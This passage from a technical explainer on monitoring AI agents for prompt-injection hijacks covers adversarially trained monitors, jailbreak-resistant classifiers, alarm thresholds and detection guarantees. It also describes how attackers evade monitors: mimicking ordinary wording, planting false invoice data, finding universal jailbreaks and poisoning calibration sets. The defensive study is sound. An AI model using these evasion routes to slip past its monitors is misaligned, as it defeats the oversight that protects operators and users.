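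An example with two independent features shows what this can achieve. Let both follow N(0,1) in legitimate sessions. In the stored attacks, the first feature (how odd the mail's wording is) has a mean of 3, and the second (how far the payment departs from the records) has a mean of 2. Suppose also that the attacker can make the wording look ordinary but can't do anything about the payment. At a false-alarm rate of 1%:

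| Monitor | Stored attacks | Attacks with ordinary wording |
|---|---|---|
| trained on the stored attacks, uses both features | 90% | 11% |
| trained against the worst variant, uses the payment only | 37% | 37% |

Adversarial training makes the monitor rely more on what the attacker cannot change, but the monitor then detects fewer of the old attacks. To catch 90% of the adapted attacks, the company would have to accept a false-alarm rate of 24%, or about 23,500 false alarms a month. No training method can improve on this trade-off as long as the monitor uses only these two features.

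### A detector that is easy to distract

*DataSentinel* (Yupei Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies the min–max scheme to planted instructions. Its detector checks incoming text, such as an email, before the agent acts on it. The detector prompts a separate language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key doesn't appear in the output, the text has probably distracted the model, and the detector raises an alarm. *DataSentinel* fine-tunes this model to be as easy to distract as possible.

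Let K(x) be the loss for producing the key after reading the text x, which is small when the model returns the key. Let G(x) be small when the agent's own model carries out the planted task. The inner search looks for attacked text x′ that minimises

K(x′) + α·G(x′),

so the text must both slip past the detector and still work on the agent. The outer update adjusts the detection model to minimise

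−K(x′) + β·K(x),

averaged over attacked texts x′ and clean texts x. It thus learns to lose the key on attacked text and keep it on clean text. To save time, the search optimises only a short passage shared by all the attacks in a round. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $0.90 to rent.

The test included attacks that the group designed specifically against the detector, with more freedom than the ones in training. In the strongest of these, the planted instruction asked for a text's sentiment (positive or negative), while the application's own task varied. The table gives the share of attacks missed:

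| Detection model | Six other tasks | Application also judges sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| not fine-tuned | 18% to 53% | 93% |
| fine-tuned on fixed attacks | 16% to 43% | 96% |
| fine-tuned with the inner search | 0% to 6% | 87% |

Comparing the last two rows gives the best evidence here that the inner search itself helps. Fine-tuning on fixed attacks did little against an attacker who knew the detector.

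The 87% is due to a limit of the idea. When the attacker wants the same kind of task done as the user, misleading data may be enough without an instruction, so nothing distracts the detection model. For example, an invoice can state a false account number, and the agent was going to pay an invoice anyway.

The detector raised one false alarm in 700 clean texts, but these were texts such as film reviews, news sentences and text messages, most of which are unlikely to contain instructions. Business mail is full of requests, and Liu, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may flag harmless instructions. The company would therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own mail.

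The min–max scheme also did not fix a weaker design. The group fine-tuned the same language model as an ordinary classifier of clean and attacked text. This classifier wrongly flagged between 10% and 98% of the clean texts, depending on the task. With adversarial training, the range was 30% to 72%.

### Human attackers in place of the inner search

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard chatbots against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They classify conversations rather than agent traces, but people have spent thousands of hours attacking them, with money at stake. A language model writes their training examples from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

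Sharma and colleagues extended this data with automated red teaming, in which a language model wrote new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. This replaces the inner search but is less demanding, because the model does not optimise its attacks against the classifier's current parameters. In automated tests that included attacks held out from training, the guarded chatbot refused over 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

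Human attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an earlier prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. However, that prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the attack result doesn't describe the later version.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past such classifiers when these judged questions and answers separately. Their replacement reads each answer together with the question. To save money, they then put a cheap monitor in front of an expensive one. In the final version, a linear probe reads everything and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the system combines the two scores. Attackers tried to break each version, and a "serious failure" here means an attack that got detailed answers to more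 than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Serious failures | Attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| cheap classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

These attacks count as new because people devised them against the system being tested. The cost saving is certain, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the rates suggest. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious failures, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The rewards and the questions also changed between tests. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools.

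The probe and the language model work well together because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, their scores agreed less than those of two separate language models, and combining them stopped more attacks than using either alone. The weights for combining the scores came from the same test data, but equal weights were nearly as good. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade for Google's models. Its probe is trained on hard negatives and has two thresholds. A prompted language model, which needs no training, decides only the cases that score between those thresholds.

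### What carries over to new attacks

Experiments with images can separate the contributions more cleanly because the inner search is easier. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave an image classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check it. The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the classifier's answer.

Their inner search looks for a slightly altered image that makes the classifier choose a wrong class, leads the verifier away from the right one, and produces activations typical of the wrong class. They call a class's typical activations its signature. The outer update trains the verifier to identify the right class for both clean and altered images, and an extra loss term keeps its outputs on clean images close to the classifier's.

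On the CIFAR-10 photographs, removing the adversarial training reduced the AUROC under attack from 0.82 to 0.01. At 0.01, nearly every altered image looked less suspicious than nearly every clean one. The signatures helped the verifier on clean images but did not improve detection. Averaged over three runs, the AUROC was 0.79 with them and 0.83 without.

Even the trained verifier detected only 39% of the altered images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It did equally well against two search methods not used in training, but both had the same limit on how much any brightness value could change. Detection fell to 3% against an attack that instead limited the total change to the image, although on another dataset, STL-10, the verifier detected 62% of these attacks. Robustness thus carried over to new ways of searching the same set A(a), but not reliably to a different set. The verifier also classified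 only 86% of clean images correctly, compared with 93% for the original classifier.

The builder's description of what an attacker can change limits the attacks used to train an agent monitor. If the inner search varies only the wording of the planted line, there is no particular reason to expect the monitor to catch an attacker who uses another tool or spreads the theft over several sessions.

| Objective | What the score estimates | What speaks for it | Tests beyond the training attacks |
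|---|---|---|---|
| reconstruction, one-class | distance from normal traces | needs no attacks | F1 of 0.53 to 0.69 on altered traces in *Trajectory Guard* |
| match with the task, plus reconstruction | how well the trace fits the request | mismatched pairs cost nothing | 86% of RAS-Eval attacks, false-alarm rate unknown |
| reference sample, outlier exposure | u/p₀, rarity relative to the reference | covers gaps in the attack generator | improved detection of unfamiliar images and texts |
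| supervised classification | q/p₀, resemblance to generated attacks | AUROC of 0.975 for Zavrak | new tasks, but the same kinds of attack |
| written verdict | probability of each verdict | also locates the faulty step | a new domain, but the same kinds of damage |
| adversarial training | resemblance to the worst variants found | helps against attackers who know the monitor | 0% to 6% missed on six tasks and 87% on a seventh for Liu, Jia and colleagues; 2% to 62% detected after a change of attack type for Vashagh and Razavi-Far |

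## Setting the alarm threshold

The trained monitor gives each session a score, and the company must decide how high a score has to be to raise an alarm. It can choose a threshold that will almost certainly keep the false-alarm rate below 1%. This can be proved even for a badly trained monitor, but no comparable proof exists for the detection rate.

The company can measure how high legitimate sessions score without any attack data. It has 99,900 legitimate sessions a month, so it can keep some out of training as a calibration set and score them. The result applies to next month's legitimate sessions if the old and new ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

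Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), who developed *E-valuator* to stop agents that are heading for a wrong answer, note that an operator can limit misses in the same way by swapping the two classes. By the rule explained below, 14 hijacked traces are enough to guarantee a detection rate of 80% with 95% confidence, but only if those traces are exchangeable with future hijacks. The hijacks the company has found and its synthetic ones probably are not, and attackers have good reason to change their methods. This is less of a problem when limiting false alarms, because employees seldom change how they work in order to set off alarms.

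### Counting down from the highest score

If the threshold is set at the score that 1% of the calibration traces exceed, the true false-alarm rate can still be above 1%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested this approach on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds kept the true false-alarm rate within the limit, and cross-validation did no better. The threshold comes out too low when the calibration set happens to contain few odd sessions.

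Their rule adds a safety margin of exactly the right size. Sort the n calibration scores from lowest to highest, T₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ T₍ₙ₎, and raise an alarm when a new score is above T₍ₖ₎. Let t* be the unknown score that a share α of all legitimate sessions exceed. The false-alarm rate is above α only if T₍ₖ₎ is below t*, which means that at least k of the n calibration scores lie below t*. Each of them does so with probability 1 − α, independently of the others, so

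P(false-alarm rate > α) = Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n traces. The company picks the smallest k for which this probability is at most δ, for example 5%. The formula contains nothing about the monitor or the shape of its scores. (If several traces can have the same score, the sum is an upper limit.)

The strictest choice is k = n, where the threshold is the highest calibration score and the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. For a 1% limit and 95% confidence, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least log 0.05 / log 0.99, or 298.1. The company therefore needs at least 299 calibration traces, because with fewer, even the highest score doesn't guarantee the 1% limit with 95% confidence.

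With 1,000 traces, the right threshold is the fifth-largest score. It is too low only if four or fewer scores lie above t*. The expected number is ten, and the probability of four or fewer is 2.9%. The probability of setting the threshold too low rises to 6.6% with the sixth-largest score, which is over the limit, and to 58% with the obvious threshold, which ten traces exceed.

The margin costs some detection, and a larger calibration set reduces that cost. The last column below uses the earlier example, in which legitimate scores follow N(0,1) and synthetic attacks N(3,1), and shows the detection rate at the average false-alarm rate:

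| Calibration traces | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Detection of synthetic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | fifth-largest | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th-largest | 0.84% | 73% |
| unlimited | t* itself | 1% | 75% |

### A guarantee on average and a guarantee for one company

Conformal p-values offer a weaker promise that needs fewer traces. For a new trace x, the p-value is

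p(x) = (1 + number of calibration traces scoring at least as high as x) / (n + 1).

If x is legitimate and exchangeable with the calibration traces, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 traces, so the probability that its p-value p(x) is at most α is no more than α. A company that flags every session with a p-value of 1% or less needs at least 99 calibration traces. With 1,000, it flags every session that scores above the tenth-largest calibration score.

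Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the company has only one. The false-alarm rate varies from set to set, in this case following a Beta(10, 991) distribution. The mean is 1%, but there is a 46% chance that the company's own rate is higher, and the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 0.54% to 1.6%. Because the threshold stays the same, the company could get about 540 false alarms every month, or about 1,600. The order-statistic rule gives a guarantee for the calibration set in hand, with a stated risk δ of being wrong. Here, the average guarantee puts the threshold at the tenth-largest calibration score, and the order-statistic rule puts it at the fifth-largest.

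The order-statistic rule covers a single limit α, which the company must fix beforehand. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that hold for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 traces and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The adjusted p-values suit a company that wants several alarm levels or wants to look at the scores before setting a threshold.

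P-values computed from the same calibration set also have correlated errors, which matters when an operator pools sessions. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that when there are three times as many new traces as calibration traces, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%. If the company used 1,000 calibration traces to test whether a month of 100,000 sessions contains any attack, the false-alarm rate would be 43% by their formula. The effect is negligible for ten sessions from one sender.

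All of these rules need fine-grained scores. Suppose a language model grades sessions from 0 to 10 and gives 3% of the legitimate ones a 10. The company can then flag 3% of legitimate sessions or none, but not 1%. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which sets thresholds for phishing filters, found that the usual adjustments had no effect at low false-alarm rates when outputs were this coarse, and that averaging repeated answers from the model improved the trade-off.

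"Calibration" has a second meaning in machine learning. A classifier is also called calibrated if 90% of the traces to which it gives a probability of 0.9 are attacks, and likewise for other probabilities. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that detectors with similar AUROCs differed widely in detection at low false-alarm rates, and suggested poor calibration as a possible cause. But rescaling the scores without changing their order does not improve detection at a given false-alarm rate, because a threshold set by rank still flags the same traces. If detection is poor at a 1% false-alarm rate, too many attacks score no higher than the oddest legitimate traces, and the monitor needs a score that separates the two better.

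### Forty checks in one session

A monitor that can stop a payment has to check the session after every step. If the checks are independent and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor interrupts 33% of legitimate 40-step sessions (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), compared with the 4.9% calculated earlier for five-step sessions. For this reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which compares detectors that screen each tool output, also reports the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged output.

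The operator can avoid the problem by calibrating on whole sessions. A session triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore record only the highest score of each legitimate calibration session and apply the order-statistic rule to these maxima. With 1,000 sessions, the threshold is the fifth-largest maximum. The maxima already reflect session length and the dependence between steps.

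The resulting limit applies to all sessions taken together, not to each kind of session. Suppose half the company's sessions have five steps, half have 40, and step scores are independent. A threshold that flags 1% of all legitimate sessions then flags 0.2% of the short ones and 1.8% of the long ones, so the employees with the longest tasks get most of the interruptions. Calibrating the two groups separately would fix this, but each would need its own 299 traces. Some guarantees apply to units smaller than a session. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), for example, calibrates on individual fields of tool calls, such as one argument of a payment, and a per-field limit is little help in predicting how many sessions an alarm will interrupt.

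#### Evidence as a bet

Another approach gives a threshold that stays valid however often the operator looks. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average over legitimate sessions is at most 1. One can picture it as money. Somebody starts with €1 and, before each step, bets on what the agent will do next, at odds that would be fair if the session were legitimate. Since fair bets don't make money on average, at most 1% of legitimate sessions can ever turn the €1 into €100. This is Ville's inequality,

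P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α,

where Eₜ is the bettor's money after step t. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm as soon as Eₜ reaches 100, after the third step or the four-hundredth.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that a p-value's guarantee fails when the decision to stop depends on the data seen so far, whereas e-values from different times can be multiplied. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions e-detectors, a further extension for changes that begin at an unknown time, which is the problem Page's test addresses.

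The running product of likelihood ratios from Wald's test is an e-value. For a monitor trained on synthetic attacks, with generator distribution q, the average ratio over legitimate sessions is

Σₓ p₀(x) · q(x)/p₀(x) = Σₓ q(x) = 1,

whatever q is. A poor generator therefore cannot raise the false-alarm rate of this test, although it can make the money grow too slowly, or shrink, during a real attack. An error in p₀, the description of normal work, does break the guarantee, and nobody knows p₀ exactly for an agent's sessions.

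Sadhuka and colleagues deal with this by combining both ideas. They begin with the scores that an existing verifier gives after each step. On one part of the calibration data, they train a small classifier for each step to estimate the ratio from the scores so far. On the other part, they take each successful session's highest ratio and set the threshold by the order-statistic rule instead of at 1/α. They tested the method on two tool-calling agents and one reasoning model, where the task was to recognise runs that would end in a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, the results were:

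| Method | Wrong runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| verifier's own score as a probability | 84% | 60% |
| estimated ratio with a variant of the 1/α threshold | 84% | 41% |
| verifier's score with the order-statistic rule | 36% | 12% |
| estimated ratio with the order-statistic rule | 78% | 31% |

A limit of 40% is far above the company's 1%. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration runs were enough in their tests, but a 1% limit would require at least 765 legitimate sessions if the error is split between α and δ their way.

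Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, doubt that E-valuator's added complexity is justified. They compared it with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score, using mathematical solutions and conversations with people who tried to provoke harmful answers. On the mathematical problems, E-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded its 5% and 10% limits for one of two models. The simple threshold caught a competitive number of failures and raised its alarms earlier, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues had found their own method faster. Different measures may explain part of the conflict. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures a monitor catches, so a monitor that also catches some late ones looks slower. Neither group tested hijacks.

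### Why most alarms are false

A guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1% can still mean that nearly every alarm is false. Axelsson (2000) made this point about computer networks in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them produced by two intrusions. Even a detector that recognised every intrusive record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

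In the earlier example with a 1% false-alarm rate, 75 of the company's 1,074 alarms (7%) were real. When the monitor detected 9% of the hijacks instead of 75%, fewer than 1% of the alarms were real.

Written as odds, the formula for precision shows which rate matters more:

true alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] · (d / a).

With a prevalence π of 0.1%, the first factor is 1/999. For half the alarms to be real, the detection rate d must be 999 times the false-alarm rate a. Improving detection from 75% to 100% would raise precision only from 7% to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth at the same detection rate would raise it to 43%.

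A higher threshold cuts false alarms, but it also loses hijacks. For the synthetic attacks at N(3,1), the options look like this:

| False-alarm rate | Hijacks caught | False alarms | Precision | Fewest calibration traces (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 999 | 7% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 66 | 500 | 12% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 100 | 32% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 24 | 10 | 70% | 29,956 |

The company can also limit the share of false alarms without knowing the prevalence. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m sessions in a month and finds the largest number R for which the R-th smallest p-value is at most qR/m. It then flags the R sessions with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sessions is at most q, on average over calibration sets. With q = 50%, the procedure can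 flag 70 of 100,000 sessions only if their p-values are 0.00035 or lower, which requires at least 2,857 calibration traces. The procedure can run only at the end of the month, so it suits an audit but not a monitor that blocks payments.

### Workload and costs

One way to choose among these options is by how many alarms the company's analysts can read. If they can read 200 a month, the company can score last month's sessions and set the threshold at the 200th-highest score. This requires no assumption about attacks. In the example, it gives a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, and 51 of the 200 alarms are hijacks if real hijacks resemble the synthetic ones.

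The other way is to compare costs. An alarm is worth raising when the expected loss from ignoring the session is at least the expected cost of a needless check, which gives a limit for the likelihood ratio:

Λ(x) ≥ [(1 − π) / π] · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If a false alarm costs €20 of an analyst's time, a missed hijack costs the €1,840 invoice amount, and every alarm comes early enough to save the money, the limit is 999 × 20 / 1,840, or 10.9. With the example's distributions, this corresponds to a threshold of 2.30 and a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Each month, the monitor catches 76 hijacks, misses 24, and raises 1,086 false alarms. The false alarms cost about €21,700 and the missed hijacks about €44,200. Without a monitor, the company would lose €184,000 a month.

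By this calculation, a precision of under 7% is acceptable, because the company spends about €290 on false alarms for each €1,840 it saves. But the calculation assumes that analysts read the thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in a system long before its precision fell that low, and that even half the alarms being false was too many.

The calculation also depends on the detection rate, which, unlike the false-alarm rate, is not guaranteed. If real hijacks score around 1 instead of 3, the false-alarm rate is still 1.1%, but the same threshold catches only 10 of the hijacks. That saves about €18,000, less than the company spends on reading the false alarms.

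A company that can respond to alarms in several ways can set several thresholds. *ConformalGuard* uses conformal p-values to sort emails into four tiers: automatic clearance, review by an analyst, review by a specialist, and automatic blocking. It limits the share of legitimate emails that reach each tier or a stricter one. In its phishing test, where 2% of emails were phishing, conformal thresholds reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. The company could similarly have an analyst read any session that scores above a moderate threshold, and hold back a payment only above a much higher one.

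### What voids the guarantee

Everything above assumes that fresh legitimate sessions are exchangeable with the calibration set. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how far the false-alarm rate can exceed its limit when they are not. It tested a guardrail that compares the text of agents' replies, for two language models called Luna and Sol. The chosen threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate calibration replies for either model, which by the order-statistic rule supports a false-alarm limit of about 1.5% with 95% confidence. On legitimate replies with new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% for Luna and 35.9% for Sol. For Luna, it also detected only 1 of 19 cases that the guardrail should have caught, compared with 11 before the threshold was raised.

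More calibration data of the same kind would not have helped. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set a threshold for a jailbreak detector on harmless prompts from a curated collection. The detector's false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% on other prompts from that collection, but not on prompts from real users. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts produced fewer false alarms, so the problem was the kind of prompt used, not the sample size. The equivalent change for the company would be a new department, a new tool or a new language model inside the agent. Abbasi and colleagues found that fixed thresholds fail on unfamiliar tools, and that resetting them on unlabelled traces only partly helps.

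The guarantee is also weaker when the calibration traces depend on one another, which Tong and colleagues name as a limit of their rule. If 1,000 traces consist of 100 groups of ten nearly identical sessions, the company effectively has about 100 observations, too few for any threshold at the 1% limit. Reusing the calibration set causes a similar problem. A builder who compares twenty versions of the monitor on one set and keeps the one that looks best needs a fresh set for the final threshold. A builder who retrains the monitor also needs a fresh set.

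Undetected hijacks in the calibration set can raise the threshold, which makes the monitor miss more attacks. A set of 1,000 unlabelled sessions will contain one hijack on average. If that hijack has the highest score, the threshold, set at the fifth-largest score, is only the fourth-largest legitimate score and so slightly too high. The false-alarm limit still holds, but detection in the example falls from 66% to about 64%. The loss can be larger with a set of 299 traces, because the highest score alone sets the threshold and there is a 26% chance that the set contains at least one hijack. Half of the synthetic attacks score above 3, so if a hijack with a score of 3 set the threshold, the monitor would miss the other half.

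*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023), which describes a detector for models with a hidden trigger planted in them, allows for such outliers by discounting the m highest calibration scores. When there are no outliers, this adjustment causes more false alarms. With 1,000 legitimate traces and a nominal 1% limit, discounting the ten highest scores raises the average false-alarm rate under the paper's formula from 1.1% to 2.0%.

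Attackers may also contribute to the calibration set on purpose. Beznosov (2012) notes in the lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* that attackers can teach an anomaly detection system to regard their activities as ordinary. The order-statistic rule is vulnerable to this because only a few scores decide the threshold. Five extreme scores among the 1,000 are enough to push it above every legitimate score. If the company draws its 1,000 traces at random from the month's 100,000 sessions, an attacker would need about 500 such sessions to get five into the sample on average. Because so few scores matter, an analyst can also check every trace that could have moved the threshold much by reading the 20 highest-scoring calibration sessions, then remove only the confirmed attacks.

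## Stating a detection rate that holds against an attacker

Any detection rate the company states, unlike its false-alarm limit, depends on an assumption about how attackers choose their attacks. The table lists four assumptions, roughly in order of how much freedom they leave the attacker. The first two limits in the table hold with 95% confidence.

| Assumption: attackers … | What the builder can claim | Example |
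|---|---|---|
| draw attacks from the builder's generator | after n tests without a miss, the miss rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 300 tests: at most 1% |
| choose the worst of the tested families of attack | the same formula, with n tests in every family | ten families with 30 tests each: at most 9.5% |
| draw from a distribution within total variation distance d of the generator's | detection is at least the rate on synthetic attacks minus d | 75% and d = 10%: at least 65% |
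| take any attack from the generator and change it by up to r | detection is at least the share of attacks that no such change can hide | 75% unchanged, r = 0.5: at least 57% |

### Fresh attacks from the same generator

If a monitor's true miss rate is m, it gets through n independent tests without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the builder can rule out every m for which this probability is below 5%, which leaves

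m ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. After 300 synthetic attacks without a miss, the miss rate is therefore at most 1%. The same reasoning gave the minimum of 299 calibration traces for a false-alarm limit of 1%. If the monitor catches 240 of the 300 attacks, its measured detection rate is 80%, and the builder can claim at least 76%.

The tests have to be independent. Suppose the 300 attacks come from ten templates, and the monitor either catches every attack from a template or misses them all. The builder then has only ten independent observations, and ten tests without a miss support an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate. The appropriate limit usually lies between 1% and 26%, so a builder should report the number of templates as well as the number of traces.

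More tests make the limit tighter, but they don't extend the claim beyond the generator.

### The worst of several families

Suppose the generator produces ten families of attack in equal numbers, and the monitor catches every attack in nine families but only half of those in the tenth. The average detection rate is 95%, but an attacker who discovers the weak family can use it and be detected only 50% of the time.

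With 30 tests in each family and no misses, the worst family's miss rate is at most 9.5%, by the same formula with n = 30. Nobody knows which family is the worst, but because it is one particular family, the claim is wrong only if the monitor passed that family's 30 tests by luck. A builder who publishes a separate limit for each family has ten chances to be wrong, so keeping the total risk at 5% means allowing 0.5% for each family, which raises every limit to 16%. A limit of 1% for the worst family would require 299 tests in each family, or 2,990 in total.

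An attacker may also have far more options than any list of attack families contains. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, measured how much average and worst-case detection can differ. They studied a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, not AI agents. Four models use the readings to predict the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the accumulator. A detector reduces the same readings to eight numbers that stay close to zero in normal operation, and raises an alarm when the sum of their squares is too large. At a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, the detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel.

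They then considered an attacker who controls one to four channels and can scale and shift each channel's readings. For 64.7% of the combinations of prediction and channels, the detector was "first-order blind", meaning some small manipulation changes the prediction but leaves the detector's eight numbers practically the same. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the random corruptions affected one channel and most of the audited combinations include three or four.

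Let the vector b contain the attacker's small adjustments, let the matrix J give their effect on the detector's numbers, and let the vector u give their effect on the prediction. The detector is blind if some b changes the prediction (u·b ≠ 0) without changing the detector's numbers (Jb = 0). An attacker with four channels has eight adjustments, so if the detector computes only four numbers, some nonzero b must have Jb = 0. A random corruption almost never points exactly in the direction of such a b. The detector was blind for at least 98.9% of the combinations when it used four numbers or fewer, and for none when it used all 85 available numbers.

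Chebolu and colleagues also grade directions that the detector registers only weakly. Their margin,

Γ = min ‖Jb‖ over all b with u·b = 1,

is the least evidence an attacker must leave per unit of harm. For one pair of channels, it differed by a factor of more than 400 between the four predictions, although the detector was the same. A detector can therefore be adequate for one purpose and nearly useless for another.

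A low margin does not prove that an undetected attack exists, because the calculation is exact only for very small changes. Chebolu and colleagues searched 680 held-out cases for attacks that work in practice and found them in 94 cases. Checking the cases in order of margin found a median of four such cases in the first ten checks, compared with none in random order. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the prediction responds to the attacker's adjustments, worked about as well.

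Independent checks can remove the blind spots. In a second experiment, on crop yields, a linear detector missed harmful manipulation of six of the 31 combinations of five data sources. A direct check on the fertiliser figures reduced the number of missed combinations to two, and a check on acreage reduced it to zero. The payment company could similarly give its monitor the list of accounts on file, which the sender of an email can't alter.

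### Real attacks close to the synthetic ones

Total variation distance lets us state a detection rate that covers attacks nobody has listed. The probability of an alarm can differ between synthetic and real attacks by at most the distance d between their distributions. If d is 10%, a monitor that detects 75% of synthetic attacks detects at least 65% of real ones.

In the earlier example, synthetic attack scores follow N(3,1) and real attack scores follow N(1,1). The total variation distance d between these distributions is 0.68, so the bound guarantees a detection rate of only 7%. This is close to the true rate of 9%, but the bound is useful only when d is small.

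Measuring d requires a representative sample of real attacks, and a company that had one could measure the detection rate on it directly. The hijacks a company has already found are not such a sample. A classifier trained to tell real attacks from synthetic ones can only give a lower limit on d, because a better classifier might find differences it missed. Attackers can also increase d whenever they like. A builder can therefore honestly state only a conditional detection rate, such as "at least 65% if d is at most 10%".

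Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, uses a different distance for a detector of poisoned agent memory. The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the scores of one distribution to turn it into the other. If neither distribution of scores has a density above g, the detection rates differ by at most

√(2gW),

plus a term for calibration error. A builder can sometimes calculate W from a limit on how far an attacker can move each score. However, the bound is very loose. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, moving every score by 0.1 allows a loss of 28 percentage points, while the actual loss in the example would be about three.

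### Certificates for bounded changes

A certificate proves that the monitor will still flag one specific attack trace after any change to it within a stated bound, including changes that no tester has tried.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the score can change. Treat a trace as a list of numbers, and suppose the score f never changes by more than L per unit of distance. L is called a Lipschitz constant. A trace with a score above the threshold θ then stays above it after any change smaller than

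(f(τ) − θ) / L.

With a threshold of 2.33 and L = 1, the monitor is still certain to flag a synthetic attack that scores 3 after any change of up to 0.67. In the example where scores follow N(3,1), the monitor flags 75% of the unchanged attacks. It is certain to flag 57% of them after any change of up to 0.5, 37% for changes up to 1, and 9% for changes up to 2.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, apply the idea to image classifiers. Their attacker alters an image x slightly, by δ, so that the classifier chooses a wrong class, and the detector has to reject the altered image x̂. The argument uses the margin q, the difference between the classifier's highest output and the next highest. For x, the output of the right class exceeds that of the wrong class by at least q(x). For x̂, the wrong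 class is ahead by at least q(x̂). The attack must therefore have changed the difference between these two outputs by at least q(x) + q(x̂). If L limits how fast the outputs can change, this difference can change by at most √2·L·‖δ‖, so

q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·‖δ‖ − q(x).

The defender does not know the original image, but q(x) is never negative. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of at most √2·L·ε therefore catches every successful attack that changes the image by ε or less.

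The detector also rejects every ordinary image with a small margin. Zhang and colleagues measured the cost on the CIFAR-10 photographs with SortNet, a network built so that L is 1:

| Largest change ε | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified detection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% | 95.0% |

A change of 0.5 is small, because spreading it evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values alters each by less than 1% of the possible range. Yet a false-alarm rate of 58.5% would give the company more than 58,000 false alarms a month. Zhang and colleagues report a higher rate, 86%, for a detector that uses SortNet's own certified radius. The two tests look identical as described, so it is unclear why the figures differ.

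For ordinary networks, nobody knows a useful value of L, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each image. They offer a full certificate when L is known, a conditional one when the estimate is large enough, and only an empirical result otherwise. In tests on VGG16, a standard network, their two detectors rejected every attack of size 0.1, with a false-alarm rate of about 30%. About three quarters of the attacks met the condition for a certificate.

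The share of certified attacks fell to about 9% when the attacks took the detector into account, although the detectors still rejected every attack. Estimating L with more computation raised the share again, to 98% for one detector and 78% for the other. Checking the condition also requires the original image. A tester has that image and can count how many attacks in an experiment met the condition, but an operator receives only the altered image and so can't check the condition for a live input.

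#### Certificates from random noise

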